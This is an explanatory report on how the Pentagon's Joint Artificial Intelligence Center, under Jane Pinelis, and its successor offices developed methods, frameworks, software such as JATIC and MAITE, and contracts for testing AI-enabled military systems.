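# AI testing and assurance at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under Jane Pinelis

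## Why the Pentagon needed a new way to test machine learning

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the US Department of Defense's central office for artificial intelligence from 2018 to 2022. Jane Pinelis, a statistician who had spent much of her career testing military equipment, became its first chief of test and evaluation in January 2020. Test and evaluation is the military's formal process for measuring whether a system works, is safe and suits its users, and for reporting the results to the people who decide whether to use it. Pinelis's branch had to do this for AI-enabled systems, meaning equipment or software in which an AI model performs at least one function, but the department's established methods were poorly suited to them.

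### The center and its change of purpose

The deputy secretary of defense set up the JAIC in June 2018 under the department's chief information officer. Its first director, Air Force Lieutenant General John "Jack" Shanahan, served from December 2018 to June 2020. In those years the center developed AI products through six "mission initiatives", including one for logistics. In a May 2020 blog post, the JAIC described a test team that worked with all six and would perform algorithm, system and operational testing on every product. The team would also tell military decision-makers what risks each system carried, and write standards and procedures for the center.

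By February 2021, under the label "JAIC 2.0", the center's leaders had shifted its focus from building products to preparing the rest of the department to adopt AI, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence*. Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's chief technology officer, called it "an enabling agency". Jacqueline Tame, the acting deputy director, said two and a half years of assessing the department had shown that the building blocks for using AI across the force "are not there yet". The armed services and other components had developed their capabilities independently, which in her view prevented the department from using AI at scale.

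Before the change, the team's job was to judge the center's own products. Now it also had to supply methods, software and contracts to testers elsewhere in the department, many of whom knew little about AI.

The JAIC ceased to exist as a separate body on June 1, 2022, when the department finished merging it into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). DefenseScoop reported that the merger also included the Defense Digital Service, the Office of the Chief Data Officer and two data and AI programs. The CDAO first reported to the deputy secretary. In 2025 the department transferred it to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to Federal News Network's *CDAO’s Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026).

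### How the military normally tests equipment

Military testing has two main stages. Developmental testing is done while engineers are still building a system, to find faults and check the design against its specification. *Test Evaluation Myths and Misconceptions* (Hutchison, 2015) quotes the department's 2012 glossary, which defines developmental testing as "any engineering-type test used to verify status of technical progress", among other purposes. Operational testing comes later, when real users try the system on realistic missions. Developmental testers would measure a new radio's range and battery life, for example, while operational testers would give it to a platoon on exercise to find out whether orders got through.

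Different organizations run the two stages. The program office acquiring the system oversees developmental testing, often alongside the contractor. Each service has an operational test organization outside the program office, because people who have spent years on a system have a stake in its passing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon official who reports each year under title 10, section 139 of the US Code, sits above these organizations. The DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the director as the secretary's senior adviser on operational testing and on live-fire testing, which examines how weapons and vehicles fare against real munitions.

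Experts still disagree about how large and independent this office should be. Two of its former directors, writing in War on the Rocks, called it "the Pentagon's safety net" and objected to the recent removal of experienced civilian testers and contractors. Jones (2025), in *After DOT&E*, views the May 2025 directive that reorganized the office more favorably, as a reform meant to cut bureaucratic friction and return the office to its core statutory mission.

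The two-stage process had critics before AI was involved. Hutchison argued that operational testing should confirm that a system works, but that programs too often used it to discover problems, partly because they treated developmental testing as a purely technical exercise without users. In its report for fiscal year 2020, the DOT&E acknowledged that the department had carried out testing in a "segmented, sequential fashion" and that the strict split between the stages was delaying weapons. That year the office and the developmental testers took first steps toward combining their work on programs that included the B-21 bomber and several torpedoes and helicopters.

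The sequence was slow, but it made sense for equipment with a settled design. Once a torpedo had passed its last test, the next one off the production line would behave much the same way.

### What machine learning changes

Programmers write the rules that conventional software follows. In machine learning, they write a training procedure that adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs match a large set of examples. To train a model to recognize trucks from the air, for example, developers supply thousands of labeled pictures rather than a written description of a truck. Testers therefore have no list of rules to check the model against, and gaps or errors in the examples can become faults in the model. For this reason, OUSD(R&E), the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, advises testers to evaluate the data sets as well as the models.

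In *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD*, a slide talk to a university research center for systems engineering, Pinelis (2021) described the central difficulty: testers "can test only fraction of AI's operational space", and generalizing from the results is "difficult to impossible".

The operational space is the full set of conditions that a system may meet. If ten factors, such as altitude, weather, terrain and sun angle, affect an aerial image detector, and each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. Ordinary equipment can also face too many combinations to test, but testers can use physics to estimate its performance in untested conditions. For example, the strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so an engineer can measure performance at a few chosen ranges and estimate it at the ranges in between.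 OUSD(R&E) says that comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states is feasible only when testers can interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them, and that machine learning lacks the underlying theory for doing so.

If a model makes no mistakes on 300 test images, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent, because a model with a 1 percent error rate would get all 300 right only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the calculation assumes that the images in the field come from the same population as the test images. The 1 percent figure no longer applies if a unit moves from desert to snow, or if the enemy starts covering vehicles with netting.

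Testers may also struggle to say what a correct result would be. Pinelis described the tasks given to AI as "dynamic and poorly constrained", and said that success is hard to define or measure and failures are catastrophic. ExecutiveGov reported that she also said ethical requirements are qualitative by nature, and testers have to turn them into something "very objective, very quantifiable".

Machine learning systems also change after fielding. Developers retrain models on new data, and the surroundings shift even when the model stays the same. A test report describes one version of a model in one set of conditions, and both may be out of date within months. Pinelis concluded that the Department of Defense needed an adaptive test process across the "cradle-to-grave" life of a system. Developers also build these systems in repeated cycles, closely tied to plans for their use. The department's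 *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), an official guidebook for developmental testers, therefore directs them to examine users' trust, teamwork between people and machines, and unexpected behavior during development, while changes are still inexpensive. Under the old division of labor, much of that work would have waited for operational testing.

Only some of these difficulties are peculiar to machine learning. Frequent updates make software of all kinds harder to test. Shanahan, by then retired, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or any other cutting-edge software that needs continuous updating. He also said that nobody in the world was better at testing than the US military services. The harder problem is the lack of a theory for generalizing from test results, and more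 frequent testing does not solve it. Even the move to more frequent testing has been slow. In August 2024 the Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the department, was still calling for continuous testing that would extend into training and operations.

### Pinelis's path to the JAIC

Pinelis earned a bachelor's degree in statistics, economics and mathematics, then a master's and a doctorate in statistics, all at the University of Michigan. According to *Yevgeniya “Jane” Pinelis*, a biography from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, her specialties include the design of experiments and causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations.

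At the Marine Corps' operational test organization, Pinelis led the design and analysis of a much-publicized study on the effects of integrating women into combat roles, and she later co-wrote a book about it. She then managed a group of scientists at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that serves the Pentagon, where the group helped the DOT&E bring statistical design into military tests. She therefore came to AI with a background in operational testing, which involves measuring people and equipment under field conditions.

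Pinelis's first AI post was at Project Maven, which Shanahan led before he ran the JAIC. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work had started Maven with a memo in April 2017 to help analysts with what the Department of Defense described as millions of hours of video. The first models were meant to detect 38 classes of objects, chosen for the fight against the Islamic State. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the military sent Maven's algorithms to the battlefield in December 2017, only eight months after the memo.

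Pinelis was Maven's first director of test and evaluation, according to the think tank CSIS. Scale AI's *Responsible Speed* (2022), a recorded conversation with her, recounts that she set up a framework for evaluating models submitted by outside companies. AIAA lists models for computer vision, machine translation, facial recognition and natural language processing, a range well beyond video analysis. Her team devised metrics for several levels of testing and used test data to recommend to Maven's leaders which models to field. She also oversaw operational tests and tests of how well people and models worked together.

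These accounts show what kinds of testing Maven did and which decision the results informed. They include no scores, pass marks, or examples of leaders rejecting a model on the testers' advice, so it is hard to judge how much influence the recommendations had.

The DoD inspector general's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined how Maven oversaw its vendors. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the evaluation found that officials had monitored four contracts and a cooperative agreement in line with federal rules but had not documented their reporting metrics and procedures. The finding concerns contract management and does not show how well Maven tested its models. It suggests that a later office could not simply have taken over a complete written method for managing AI vendors.

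### "Building Trust Through Testing"

In October 2020, nine months after Pinelis joined the JAIC, Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz published "Building Trust Through Testing," which gave a diagnosis much like hers. Flournoy was a former under secretary of defense, and Haines was a former deputy national security adviser who became director of national intelligence the next year. Chefitz was a consultant at Flournoy's firm, WestExec Advisors. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted the launch on October 6, with Pinelis on the panel.

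Flournoy said there that the department had an established testing enterprise, but that it was not well suited to AI. CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development* reports three of the obstacles the paper identified: models are brittle, meaning that small changes in their inputs can make them fail; suitable data is hard to obtain; and fitting a model into a larger military system is complicated. Flournoy added that adversaries will try to poison the data or make the system malfunction. She wanted the department to pay for red teams, which attack a system to expose its weaknesses.

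The paper made 11 recommendations, according to *ONLINE Issues* (2020), a publication of the International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA). They included a coordinating body for AI testing in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, joint research with industry and universities, and a framework for matching testing to risk. The framework reflects the range of uses described in the paper's opening passage, which WestExec Advisors published. These include speeding up decisions on the battlefield, but also predictive maintenance and personnel management, where a mistake does far less harm. *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively*, a FedScoop article reprinted by CSET, also reports a proposal that Congress give the department more flexible authority to buy test tools.

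The three authors argued that better testing would speed up the use of AI, because commanders would trust systems that had passed it. Many people in the department feared that testing would slow it down, and Pinelis told the panel of a worry that testing could become a "bottleneck". The DOT&E complained about delay in its report for that year, so the worry had some basis. Testing that starts during development may well save time by catching faults early, while a long examination at the end would add delay, so the argument depends heavily on when the testing happens. A year later, Pinelis similarly said that the department did not need to be the fastest and should develop AI "fast enough and better".

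How much the military could borrow from industry was less clear. Chefitz pointed to private-sector practice in simulation and safety standards, and to self-driving car accidents that the military might not wish to repeat. Pinelis said that "we have to come up with our own solutions". A National Academies committee later gave both views some support. It said that companies were using test methods for autonomous vehicles and chatbots, but that military systems were more complex, more consequential and more heavily regulated.

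JAIC officials had given interviews for the paper, so its agreement with Pinelis does not independently confirm her views. The paper did put the problem before people outside the testing profession. In October 2021 Pinelis said the field had consisted of "boutique solutions" and high-level theory five years earlier, and of more general research and concrete frameworks two years earlier. She estimated that use across the whole department was still two years away.

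### Pinelis's posts from 2020

Pinelis left the CDAO before that date. Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI models, described her as the office's chief of AI assurance when it posted its conversation with her on October 20, 2022. She was at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory by August 1, 2023, the date of the ChinaTalk podcast episode *How Can the Pentagon Trust AI?* She therefore left between those dates, unless Scale AI posted the recording long after making it.

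- January 2020: first chief of test and evaluation at the JAIC (in full, chief of test, evaluation and assessment).
- January 2022: first chief of AI assurance at the JAIC.
- June 2022: chief of AI assurance at the CDAO, after the merger.
- Between October 2022 and August 2023: departure from the CDAO; by August 2023, chief AI engineer at the Applied Physics Laboratory.

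## How the JAIC planned to test a system, from model to mission

In June 2021, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on evaluating AI. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*, Pinelis told the opening panel that testing at the Department of Defense had four pillars: testing the algorithm on reserved data, system integration, human systems integration, and operational tests. Testers thus begin with the model alone, then add the machine around it, its users, and finally a realistic mission. In her October 2021 talk, Pinelis called the process "tailorable", meaning that testers scale each step to the mission's requirements.

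Human systems integration is the study of whether people can understand, direct and properly rely on a system. It was a recent addition to the list, since the JAIC's May 2020 account included only algorithm, system and operational testing. Pinelis's team at Project Maven had already tested how well people and models worked together, so the change probably made existing work a separate step in the process.

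### Testing the model on held-out data

To test a model alone, testers need held-out test data, which are examples with known answers that the developers have never seen, because a model can score well on familiar examples by memorizing them. In the FERET evaluations of face recognition, which a NIST scientist described at the workshop, the evaluators likewise gave researchers part of the data for developing their algorithms and withheld the rest.

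The tester runs the model on the held-out examples and compares its outputs with the known answers. For a vehicle detector, two common measures are recall, the share of real vehicles it finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are vehicles. The scores help leaders choose among competing models. By May 2020 the JAIC's team had acquired a test harness, software that runs such comparisons in a standard way, to evaluate vendors' models for the logistics initiative and recommend which to field.

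A good overall score can mislead. As an invented example, suppose a detector finds 900 of the 1,000 vehicles in the held-out images, but only 40 of the 1,000 appear in night images.

| Invented test data | Vehicles | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | ± 2 points |
| Day | 960 | 870 | 91% | ± 2 points |
| Night | 40 | 30 | 75% | ± 13 points |

The intervals come from the standard formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the recall and n is the number of vehicles. Night vehicles make up only 4 percent of the sample, so they barely affect overall recall. If the detector had missed all 40, it would still have been 87 percent. But a unit that met half its vehicles at night could expect the detector to find only about 83 percent of them, well below the overall interval of 88 to 92 percent.

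The night score is also imprecise because it is based on only 40 vehicles. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 88 percent, and testers would need nearly 300 night vehicles to narrow the margin of error to 5 points. If all 40 vehicles came from one flight, the uncertainty would be larger, because the formula for that margin assumes the examples are independent.

Both intervals are also valid only if images in the field come from the same population as the test images, so neither covers conditions absent from the test data. If no test image shows snow, another 100,000 desert images would not help estimate performance in snow.

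Recall also leaves out false alarms. If the detector had marked 300 rocks and sheds as vehicles, 900 of its 1,200 detections would be correct, a precision of 75 percent. Tests on stored images also can't reveal a slow onboard computer or a user who misreads the display.

### Choosing the conditions

Pinelis told the NIST workshop that the JAIC's testing principles included design of experiments and survival analysis, both standard statistical methods. NIST's summary does not explain how the center applied them. Design of experiments means choosing a small set of test conditions that yields as much information as possible about what affects performance.

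Suppose testers want to know how light, ground and camouflage affect the detector. With two values for each factor, there are eight combinations. A common design uses four of them:

- day, desert, bare vehicle
- day, snow, vehicle under netting
- night, desert, vehicle under netting
- night, snow, bare vehicle

Each value appears twice, and each pair of values from different factors appears once. Testers can therefore compare the two day tests with the two night tests, then regroup the same four results to compare desert with snow and bare vehicles with netted ones. For the invented detector, testers would also collect enough night images, rather than accept the 40 that happened to be available.

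The saving depends on the factors acting mostly separately. If the detector fails only when a netted vehicle stands on snow, it will fail only the second test. A simple analysis would then attribute the failure to daylight as much as to snow and netting. Testers can separate these effects by trying more combinations, but machine learning models may have many such narrow weaknesses.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that performance can change so abruptly with conditions that test points may have to be "denser and wider" than the usual designs provide. It also reports the CDAO's suggestion that testers give priority to unusual cases and to conditions with few training examples. Design of experiments remains useful for choosing which conditions to test, but testers cannot rely on a few well-chosen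 points to predict performance everywhere between them.

### Testing the model inside a system

Integration testing begins when engineers connect the model to the sensors, computers and software with which it will work. Pinelis's October 2021 slides listed five properties to examine:

- Functionality: whether the system can do the work for which it was intended.
- Reliability: the probability that it performs correctly for a specific length of time.
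- Interoperability: whether computer systems from different manufacturers can readily connect and communicate.
- Compatibility: whether two or more applications can work in the same environment.
- Security: the system's weaknesses and its vulnerability to attack.

A detector with excellent recall could fail on any of these. For example, the drone's processor might be too slow to examine every frame, or the ground station might misread the detector's coordinates. The results help engineers decide whether to repair the connections, retrain the model or move on to trials with users.

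Survival analysis, which models the time until an event such as a failure, is particularly useful for measuring reliability because it includes data from systems that have not failed when the test ends. In another invented example, ten drones fly for up to 50 hours each. Four fail, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 hours, and the other six are still working when the test stops. Together the drones flew 400 hours with four failures, or one failure per 100 hours. If the failure rate is constant, a drone has about a 61 percent chance of completing 50 hours. Averaging only the four failure times would give 25 hours, which is far too low because it leaves out the six drones that did not fail.

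For an AI-enabled system, the event could also be accuracy falling below an acceptable level. But the estimate, like the detector's scores, applies only to conditions similar to those in the test. Integration tests can also miss problems that appear only when busy people use the equipment.

### Testing people and the system together

In human systems integration tests, testers give the system to its intended users and study how they work with it. Testers can measure users' workload, how well they predict the system's behavior, and whether they rely on it at the right times. The results inform decisions about displays, training and which tasks to leave to people.

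Pinelis's framework organized these questions around US Air Force officer John Boyd's model of combat decisions, a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. To observe and orient, users need timely information in a form they understand. To decide, they need to judge "where and how to use this system". To act, they must be able to make the system do what they intend. The framework placed more than 40 terms under these headings, including the clarity of messages, inattention, and the handover of control between machine and person.

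The framework placed over-trust and under-trust under "decide". It linked over-trust to misuse, which is relying on a system more than its performance warrants, and under-trust to disuse, which is neglecting a system that would help. Analysts should trust the invented detector less at night than during the day. An analyst who relies on it equally at noon and midnight trusts it too much at night, while one who switches it off after a bad night loses its help the next day. Testers would miss this difference if they asked only about trust in general.

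Explaining a model's outputs to its users may not solve the problem. Bill Scherlis of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency warned at the NIST workshop that explanations in ordinary language can make a system appear more robust than it is. Short trials also can't show whether users who pay close attention for an afternoon will lose interest after months of routine work.

### Testing the mission

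An operational test adds the mission and a realistic threat. Testers measure whether the complete system helps its users succeed, and leaders use the results to decide whether to field it. How the system compares with existing methods also matters. Maven had no formal performance requirements for its models, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). Users accepted a model mainly when they and the Maven team agreed that it performed adequately in the field compared with the non-AI systems already in use.

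Pinelis's three-part operational framework called for "tactical" tests, smaller and more frequent trials that build toward initial operational test and evaluation, the formal trial before full production. Each would stress individual aspects of the mission, and together they would cover several environments and threats. Testers might try the detector on a night search one week and against decoys the next. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic similarly said at the NIST workshop that many somewhat reliable tests were better than a few very reliable ones. Testers would still need the full trial, because small trials have wide margins of error and testing parts of a mission separately can miss problems that arise when the parts are combined.

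The framework also treated decision-making as part of a system's performance and distinguished three types of decision:

- Perceptual decisions concern what something is, such as whether an object is a truck. Testers can often check these against a known answer.
- Procedural decisions concern how to do something, such as which route a drone should fly. Several answers may be good, so testers might compare their results.
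- Executive decisions set goals, such as whether to continue a search or protect a convoy. Testers need to know the commander's priorities to judge them.

Finally, because testers "cannot test for everything" and some failures would come as a surprise, the framework required failures to be "graceful". For example, a drone that loses its view of the ground could alert its operator and return to base instead of reporting an empty road. Testers can check such responses by covering the lens or cutting the radio link. Graceful failure protects people only if the system or its operator detects the problem, and a system that labels a bus as a tank with high confidence may trigger no alarm.

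### From the JAIC's frameworks to the department's guidance

The CDAO (2024) announced four test frameworks on May 20, 2024. They covered models, systems integration, human systems integration and operational testing, the same four areas that Pinelis had named three years earlier. The National Academies reported that the JAIC's test division had refined Maven's procedures and that the CDAO, which absorbed the division, was producing playbooks and frameworks, so there was continuity between the offices. The frameworks also use the same five integration properties and the same decision loop as Pinelis's 2021 slides, but this evidence does not establish that the CDAO's writers worked from the slides.

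The link to the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook is explicit, because one section covers the CDAO's frameworks. The guidebook gives testers much more detail than the JAIC's slides did.

For models, it calls for records of data sources, preparation methods and evaluation results, and for testers to consider how closely the test data resemble the training data. A high score on data that are too similar reveals little about how the model will perform in new conditions, while a model tested on data that are too different may fail without teaching testers anything useful. Where correct answers are unavailable, testers can use metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs respond sensibly to changes in the inputs. For example, replacing a word with a synonym should not alter a language model's result.

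The advice on integration is to add AI components gradually and test after each addition, because components that work separately can behave unexpectedly together. Even a dirty camera lens can make a model less effective. Testers may have to repeat integration tests whenever developers retrain the model.

The human framework changed most clearly. The CDAO reduced the long list of terms to 13 concepts, each with recommended actions. It advised testers to measure trust across different operating conditions and compare it with the system's actual performance, which would expose the day-and-night problem in the invented example. It also advised them to assess training with representative troops rather than engineers or hand-picked "golden" crews. The CDAO acknowledged that it had found no ready-made measures for explanations of AI outputs or for unexpected behavior arising from interactions between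 people and machines.

The CDAO broadened the term "operational testing" to include any test under realistic mission conditions, even during development. This resembles the JAIC's idea of tactical tests but also covers monitoring after fielding. The guidance recommends introducing systems in phases and setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention. The guidebook also makes the idea of graceful failure more concrete for autonomous weapons, where testing must account for whether human intervention or automatic monitoring can stop unexpected or harmful behavior.

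These documents specify what to examine more precisely than how good a result must be. The Department of Defense says that the choice of metrics depends on the mission and that measures for comparing a data set with the expected operating environment are "generally lacking". It expects testers to rely on expert judgment until tests during the system's detailed design and development provide results. For example, an expert would have to notice that the detector's images contained no snow. The guidebook leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, to future editions.

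### What the Air Force still lacked in 2023

Testers do not necessarily use the frameworks that are published. The National Academies committee examined testing in the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, and heard from its test leaders. It found no standard, repeatable process for developing, acquiring, integrating, testing and sustaining AI. Existing projects used improvised methods, although most of those it reviewed followed sound commercial practice. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this".

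Model testing was the most advanced part. One developer's work for Maven had cut the time to evaluate vendors' models on data withheld from them from months to hours. But the committee found that the available tools were heavily biased toward computer vision, measured the accuracy of models in isolation, and did not fully address what happened after a model was integrated into a larger system.

The Air Force was experienced at testing how pilots work with aircraft, but the National Academies also found that it had no standard process for devising and assessing measures of human systems integration. The committee recommended that designers set these measures early, including measures of user trust, and that testers keep assessing them after fielding.

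Testers also struggled to work out what requirements an AI model should meet, both alone and inside a larger system. An official from the DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, asked the committee, "How much testing is enough?" The committee answered that this would always depend on context, including the urgency of the mission and the risks users would accept. It agreed with the DOT&E that if a system's failure could endanger a mission or people's safety, every substantial update should be operationally tested before fielding. It suggested that a "mini-OT", or small operational test, could use realistic simulation in the future. The 2025 guidebook reports that simulation tools were not yet ready for this kind of testing.

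The committee's findings concern only the Air Force, but it judged the service to be no further behind than most other government organizations. It said matters had improved over the previous two years and credited an AI testing community that the JAIC had established. Because the DOT&E had not yet issued formal guidance on AI for the whole Defense Department, the committee recommended that the Air Force consider adopting the CDAO's frameworks in the meantime.

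The DOT&E filled that gap with *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024, and sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In September 2025, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argued in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing had concentrated on the technology's performance and reliability and had neglected its integration with the people who operate it.

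## Test software and the contract for outside testers

Testers who follow the frameworks need software to run the tests, and many also need help from outside specialists. The JAIC set out to supply both. It acquired a test harness in 2020, and in January 2022 the Army signed agreements on the JAIC's behalf that let any federal agency hire testing companies.

### How a test harness works

In April 2020 the Defense Information Systems Agency asked companies for ideas on test software for the JAIC, according to Nelson (2020). The software was to support the Joint Common Foundation, the shared cloud platform that the JAIC was planning for building and testing AI. In May the JAIC reported that its logistics harness was operating on the platform. It did not name the product or its maker, but harnesses of this kind generally work as follows:

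1. The vendor packages a model and submits it. Testers do not need to see its code, as long as it accepts data and returns answers in an agreed format.
2. The harness runs the model on held-out test data and scores its outputs by the same rules it uses for every vendor.
3. Testers compare the scores with the mission's needs and recommend whether to field the model.

Uniform rules matter because small choices can change a score. Suppose a truck fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and a detector draws a box of the same size two pixels too far to the right. The two squares share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so their overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. A tester who requires an overlap of 0.5 counts the truck as found, while one who requires 0.75 counts a missed truck and a false alarm. Vendors who scored their own models could each choose the rule that gave them the better score.

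Repeated submissions can also inflate scores. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of a detector, each with a true recall of 90 percent, and the harness tests each on 1,000 vehicles. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of them will typically score nearly 92 percent by luck. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but testers still need fresh data for a final check. The CDAO's slide deck *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) advises testers to save data for future use because their first split between training and test data will almost certainly be wrong.

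The JAIC also used the logistics harness to learn how to upload, store and update test software on the Joint Common Foundation. It planned to extend the harness to its other initiatives and eventually to testers across the department. In its account, the JAIC gave no scores and did not say which logistics models the team recommended.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, had been working with the JAIC since September 2019. MeriTalk (2020) reported that Pinelis, speaking at a GSA event on August 12, 2020, said the agency "has been helpful" in the effort to create "automated and repeatable testing". Her team wanted to test in cycles, where "you keep iterating until the product is good enough". A test harness makes this practical because testers can rerun the same test on each new version with little extra work.

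Pinelis did not say exactly what the GSA had contributed. That October, the GSA (2020) listed its achievements, including help with contract strategies for testing and with the Joint Common Foundation. The foundation was still "working towards delivering" its development and testing environments. The agency's clearest contributions were therefore to purchasing and the platform, rather than to test methods.

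### The CDAO's tools in 2022

By August 2022, two months after the merger, the CDAO had a collection of test software that it called the "T&E Factory". Jon Elliott, then the office's chief of test and evaluation, described four of the tools in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022).

| Tool | Developer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Themis | MORSE Corp | Scores vendors' models for detecting objects in video and for dividing images into regions |
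| VORTEX | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory | Evaluates models on streaming video and analyzes the data |
| Armory | Two Six and partners, for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | Measures how well models withstand deliberate attacks, and how well defenses work |
| XAI Toolkit | Universities and companies, for DARPA | Shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output |

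Themis is the closest match to the harness described above, though Elliott does not say in the slides whether it was the one the JAIC had bought in 2020. Vendors could submit models and check their test results, and Themis treated each model as a "black box", using only its inputs and outputs. VORTEX let testers build their own sequence of steps, such as altering the video before running the model.

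Armory tests how well a model withstands deliberate attacks. An attacker may change an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough that the model fails to recognize a truck in it. Testers score the model on clean images, on attacked images, and then on attacked images with a defense in place. If a hypothetical detector's recall fell from 90 to 40 percent under attack and rose to 70 percent with the defense, the defense would have restored 30 of the 50 percentage points lost. The result applies only to the attacks tested, and an enemy may invent others.

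The XAI Toolkit produces heat maps rather than a pass-or-fail result. One common technique is to cover small patches of an image in turn and record how much the model's confidence drops. If covering the road lowers confidence more than covering the truck, the model may have learned to rely on roads. Testers can then check the model on images of trucks parked in fields. Analysts can use the map to decide where to look for a fault, but they still have to confirm it.

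### How JATIC was meant to connect the tools

These tools came from different developers and did not necessarily work together. Kitware, the software company that develops the XAI Toolkit, wrote in *CDAO JATIC* that military programs were building their own test tools, with few guarantees that the software was mature or compatible with other tools. The CDAO responded with the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program of interoperable software for testing AI models. According to Elliott's slides, it would support many kinds of models, computing environments and military tasks.

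The common interface is a software library called MAITE. It specifies how a program should present a model, a data set, a metric, and an "augmentation", which alters the data to make a test harder. A programmer writes a short adapter that presents an existing model in this form, and any tool that follows MAITE can then use it. With this shared interface, connecting ten models to six tools takes 16 adapters, one for each model and one for each tool, rather than the 60 it could take to connect every pair separately.

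By February 2024 the JATIC collection included Armory, the XAI Toolkit and several newer tools. The Natural Robustness Toolkit simulates changes in cameras and viewing conditions, RealLabel looks for wrong answers in the test data, and Gradient turns results into standard reports. Themis and VORTEX were not on the CDAO's list, although MORSE Corp had developed three of the tools that were.

The JAIC had wanted the Joint Common Foundation to be the central platform for testing, but JATIC's libraries were designed to run on whatever platform a program already used. For programs without a platform, the CDAO offered RAVEN, a package of open-source software that could run in a commercial cloud, on a military supercomputer or on a local machine. Portable software suits programs that cannot easily move classified data to a shared platform, but each program has to maintain its own installation.

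JATIC's initial scope was much narrower than Elliott described. The CDAO said the program was "focused entirely on AI Model Testing", starting with image classification and object detection. It reasoned that model tests apply across many missions, whereas later stages of testing require knowledge of a particular system and its use. JATIC therefore automated model testing, the first of the four kinds of test, and left tests involving system integration, users and missions largely to other methods.

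### JATIC in 2025 and 2026

JATIC remained active. OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation* says the program is funded from fiscal year 2023 through fiscal year 2029. Developers released version 0.10.5 of MAITE on November 19, 2026, according to the package's public listing, JATIC's *MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering)*. Six days earlier, the department had renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and promised that existing programs would continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

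MAITE has changed considerably since its first release in May 2023, when its developers cautioned that it was not yet a stable version 1.0. MAITE's *Changelog* records a large revision in March 2024, based on the experience of a "growing userbase". The revision made the interface more consistent, but adapters written for earlier versions could stop working. The version number, 0.10.5, is still below 1.0, which suggests that the developers do not yet consider the interface final. Developers have also been adapting other tools to the program's standards. According to the release notes of NRTK, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, its developers added a missing label required by JATIC's testing standard.

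OpenTeams also maintains checkmaite, which lets users run JATIC's tools from a single screen. They load a model and a data set and choose a test without having to learn each tool separately. It is for people who know their data and mission but may not be data scientists, so it addresses the shortage of AI expertise among military testers. OpenTeams' *checkmaite*, an undated package listing, gives the software's version as 0.2.0.

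These tools still cover only part of the AI the military uses. MAITE is for supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers, and checkmaite handles only image classification and object detection. Neither provides a general way to test a chatbot's advice or a program that plans and takes actions. In its 2024 slides, the CDAO acknowledged that generative AI had made it more important to evaluate people and models together, which is outside JATIC's original scope.

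It is also unclear how widely the military uses JATIC. In 2024 the CDAO offered access to anyone with a military, government or federally funded research center email address, and some of the libraries are now public. Its surveys had found "widespread interest" among military programs in shared test infrastructure, but the public documentation does not give the number of users or identify a system that leaders fielded, or rejected, because of a JATIC test. Outsiders now have less information about the office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the renamed office's website listed only its top two officials.

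DOT&E, another Pentagon office, sponsored research on a test harness for the Department of Defense, described in *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024). The department was still investigating how to build one more than four years after the JAIC had said its own harness would eventually serve all the department's testers.

### A ready contract for testing services

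An office with test software still needed people to prepare the data, plan the test and interpret the scores. On February 11, 2021, Army Contracting Command–Rock Island, acting for the JAIC, asked companies to apply for blanket purchase agreements covering this work. A blanket purchase agreement is a standing arrangement that lets agencies place orders with approved vendors. The notice, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021), opened the agreements to the whole US government and attached the department's ethical principles for AI.

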